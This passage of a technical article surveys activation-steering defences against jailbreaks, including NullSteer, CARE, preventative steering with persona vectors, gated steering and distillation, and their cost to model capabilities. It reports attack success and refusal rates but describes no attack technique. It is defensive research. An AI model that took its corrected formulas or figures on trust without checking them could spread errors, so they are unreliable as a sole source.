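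Anyone implementing NullSteer should also check a sign in the term it adds to AlphaSteer's objective. The term is meant to suppress V, the change that harmful image tokens make to an activation, but the published version, |MPH_m − V|², is smallest when the matrix adds V rather than removing it.

CARE takes a different approach and treats text and images separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Fu, Lou and colleagues look for directions u along which harmful activations vary much more than harmless ones:

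ratio = (variance of harmful activations along u) / (variance of harmless activations along u)

If harmful and harmless activations both have a variance of 9 along a direction, the ratio is 1 and CARE leaves that direction alone. CARE removes a direction where the harmful variance is 2 and the harmless variance is 0.1, because the ratio is 20, even though harmful activations vary less along it than along the first. CARE therefore tends to remove directions along which harmless activations vary little.

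Fu and colleagues compute one set of directions from image tokens and another from text tokens, using the MLP outputs in a few middle layers. At run time, CARE projects out each set separately and adds back a fraction of the average harmless activation along the removed directions. It then blends the two corrected activations, giving more weight to the one with the larger correction. If the image correction has length 3 and the text correction has length 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

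Separate projections make sense if harm looks different in pictures and in words, but they don't eliminate the tax. Fu and colleagues report that attack success fell from 25–40% to below 10%, while scores on general benchmarks fell by 2–8%. They call this drop minor, but 8% could be too much for a system that reads medical forms or road signs.

CARE's published projection, I − UUᵀ, removes a direction only if the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and CARE's method of computing U does not ensure that. If harmless activations had a variance of 0.25 along a direction, the corresponding column would have length 2, and the formula would multiply that component by 1 − 4 = −3 instead of removing it. Converting the columns to perpendicular unit vectors first avoids the problem.

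### Moving the change into training

Training can make a lasting change to the weights, so that the deployed model runs without any push.

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, directions associated with traits such as flattery or malice, includes a method called *preventative steering*. Chen, Arditi and colleagues add the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model, then remove it before deployment. Adding the vector removes the training pressure on the weights to shift towards the trait. If the fine-tuning data would normally push activations 3 units towards flattery, and steering already supplies those 3 units, the model can fit the data without learning the shift. Once the steering stops, the activations return to about where they began.

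Preventative steering preserved MMLU accuracy better than fine-tuning normally and then steering against the trait at run time, though both limited the unwanted trait. Strong run-time steering lowered accuracy. Preventative steering has a narrower use than a jailbreak defence because it keeps fine-tuning from making a model worse but does not teach a finished model to refuse new attacks.

Distillation could reduce the capability tax. Developers would collect the steered model's answers to harmful prompts and the unsteered model's answers to harmless ones, then train a single model on both. The harmless answers would come from the unsteered model because a model trained on steered answers to arithmetic questions, for example, may learn their mistakes.

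Safety training does not always preserve capabilities better than steering. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful prompts. The model refused 69% of attacks, fewer than with AlphaSteer, and its MATH score fell from 45% to 27%. Circuit Breaker, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful activations, raised refusals to 84% but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 81% to 48%. Both methods were baselines in a paper promoting AlphaSteer, and the fine-tuning apparently used only refusals. Mixing in harmless examples, or projecting the safety gradient as OGPSA does, might have preserved more of the model's capabilities.

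A middle course is to train the intervention but leave the model's own weights unchanged. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained a steering method and its gate together, with a penalty on any change to neutral inputs. On Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 12.9%, while the MMLU score went from 74.19% to 74.16%. The penalty needs tuning. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, making it 50 times heavier restored the original MMLU score but left toxicity at 23.1%, barely below the unsteered 25.5%. The gate function also mattered, and one version did no better than ungated steering on the 7-billion-parameter model.

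### Choosing a remedy

The order below puts cheap changes before expensive ones:

1. Fix the smallest acceptable safety gain and the largest acceptable loss for each important ability. Without both limits, it is always possible to reduce the tax by weakening the defence.
2. If every task gets worse, lower the strength first. Then repeat the attack tests, including attacks that played no part in choosing the setting, because protection can collapse over a narrow range.
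3. If the losses come mainly from harmless inputs that didn't need steering, add a gate. Measure false alarms for each task and language, and include harmless prompts that sound alarming. Check that the gate still fires on disguised attacks.
4. If one ability suffers even under gentle steering, check the examples for contamination and recompute the vector from matched pairs. If the overlap remains, try null-space steering with a large and varied harmless sample. Measure coverage on real user requests, then test the ability itself.
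5. If run-time steering still costs too much and the developers can change the weights, try training with harmless examples in the mix. Repeat every capability test, since training can damage abilities that steering left alone.

After each change, the final comparison should use new questions and include long answers. For a vision-language model, it should also cover reading text in images and attacks that don't use printed text.

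Abandoning steering makes sense when no setting meets both limits on new data. Steering can also be unnecessary if a gate reliably recognises harmful requests and the only aim is to refuse them, because the system can return a standard refusal whenever the gate fires. That refusal cannot damage the model's reading or arithmetic, and a false alarm causes one unnecessary refusal. With such a gate, steering is useful only if it does something a refusal can't, such as making an answer less toxic when the model should still fulfil the request.
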